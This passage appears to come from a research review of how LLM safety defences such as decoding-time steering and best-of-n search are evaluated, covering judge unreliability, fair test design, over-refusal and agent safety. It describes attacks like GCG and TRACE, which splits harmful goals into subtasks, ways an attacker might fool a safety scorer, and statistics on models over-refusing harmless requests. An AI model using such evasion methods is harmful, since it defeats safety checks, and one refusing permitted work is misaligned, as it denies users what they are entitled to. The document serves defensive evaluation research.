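A judge's verdict can also depend on the prompt shown with the response. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt security, the HarmBench classifier's ratings of the same saved responses shifted by 71 to 87 points depending on whether it was given the original harmful question or the disguised version. Matching refusal phrases is even less reliable. *PandaGuard* (2025) measured the agreement between phrase matching and language model judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values between 0.07 and 0.13.

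Phrase matching does not appear to be a conservative measure in Chawla and colleagues' results, although they describe it as one. It shows refusals by the Llama base model rising from 17% to 91% on HarmBench and AdvBench combined, a gain of 74 points. The benchmarks' own judge rated 49% of the original responses safe, partly because many were incoherent, and about 97% of the new ones, a gain of about 48 points.

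Disagreements between judges vary by model and attack, so no single correction fixes them. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two common judges across ten attacks and 25 models and found differences large enough to change rankings of defences. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on 6,442 human-verified examples and found that under attack they did only slightly better than chance on average. It focuses mainly on attacks that appear to succeed because the judge labels harmless responses as harmful. A search-based defence can benefit from the opposite error if it finds harmful responses that the judge labels as safe.

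### What a fair test would look like

Evaluations should run each method at several strengths and compare the resulting curves of harm against quality. Compute should include every token that the base model and scorers process, and latency should be reported separately. Developers should tune the settings on prompts that aren't in the test. It would also make sense to include a combined method, such as best-of-n over responses from a token-level decoder, because a single steered response can't use as much compute as best-of-n.

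The final judge should be independent of the scorer, but even an independent judge can make methods look more alike than they are. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. True harmful rates of 2% and 8% would then appear as 6.7% and 11.8%, so a fourfold difference would look less than twofold. Researchers can correct for these errors if they know the judge's error rates, but those rates may differ between methods, so people should label a sample of each method's outputs.

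An evaluation should test harmless prompts as carefully as harmful ones. It should count how many more XSTest and OR-Bench requests a method refuses than the base model does. Maths or coding questions can reveal damage to abilities unrelated to safety. Einbinder and colleagues found that ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS made answers worse by intervening too often when the output was already safe. An overall average could hide this loss of quality.

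Attacks should be designed for the defence under test. In Mia and colleagues' evaluation, GCG never succeeded against the undefended Llama model, so a 0% attack success rate with a defence added doesn't show that the defence helped. If a defence steers only the opening of a response, the attack should try to elicit harmful content later on. Against best-of-n, the attacker can look for prompts that make safe responses very rare or that lead the scorer to misjudge harmful ones.

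Safety tests should let responses run to their natural length. When Chawla and colleagues steered the first six tokens of a maths model's response, the model began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. They had to steer 20 tokens to stop this. A test that cut responses off after a sentence, or only checked for refusal phrases, would have counted steering six tokens as a success.

Finally, many published samples are too small. Reliably distinguishing a 10% ASR from a 15% ASR takes nearly 700 prompts per method, or fewer if both methods answer the same prompts and the analysis compares their results prompt by prompt. With 50 prompts, a measured ASR of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

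### Large models, reasoning models and agents

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Chawla and colleagues say their results hold for Llama-3.1-70B, and *SafeSpec* (2026) tested decoding defences on Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model. SafeDecoding and a similar method slowed Qwen3-32B to 61–82% of its normal speed. SafeSpec's own method adds a small safety classifier to speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts text for the larger one to check. It ran at 2.06 times normal speed on Qwen3-32B, compared with 2.14 times for speculative decoding without the classifier, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 98% to 96%.

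Nobody seems to have published an equal-compute comparison of whole-response and token-level search on any of today's strongest models. Most token-level methods need more access than outsiders have, so the companies that run these models would have to do the full comparison.

For a reasoning model, measured safety depends on whether the reasoning or the final answer is scored. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports safety ratings over about 82,000 prompts for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model's final answers were rated safe 98.2% of the time and its reasoning 92.6%, so a search that scored the reasoning would flag about four times as many outputs as unsafe. Some of the flagged reasoning may discuss a harmful request before refusing it.

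Token-level steering can also interfere with reasoning. In Mia and colleagues' tests, SafeDecoding cut Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning from an average of 1,020 tokens to 11. The model answered almost three times as fast, but utility fell from 76% to 57% and over-refusal rose from 2.4% to 15.6%.

Safety training, an alternative to search, can make reasoning models refuse more harmless requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had over-refusal rates of 36% and 41% on XSTest, compared with 1.6% for the original. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) offers a better template for evaluation. It tests a safety reminder on five reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and measures harmful responses, over-refusal, and accuracy in maths and science. A similar study of search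 methods would fill a large gap.

For agents, which plan and use tools, the final answer is a poor measure of safety. Mia and colleagues ran an attack called TRACE, which splits a harmful goal into subtasks, on what appear to be 52 tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. The share of unsafe plans rose from 26% to 91%, while only 12% of final answers were harmful, about the same as without the attack. A defence called Self-Eval reduced harmful final answers to zero, but 94% of the plans were still unsafe. Each task also took 503 seconds with Self-Eval, compared with 122 without it.

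Best-of-n over final answers would also fail to prevent some harmful actions, because the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file by then. A safer design would score each proposed plan and tool call before the agent acts on it. The agent defences that Mia and colleagues tested do not include this kind of search, and there seems to be no published comparison of whole-plan and step-by-step search for agent safety.
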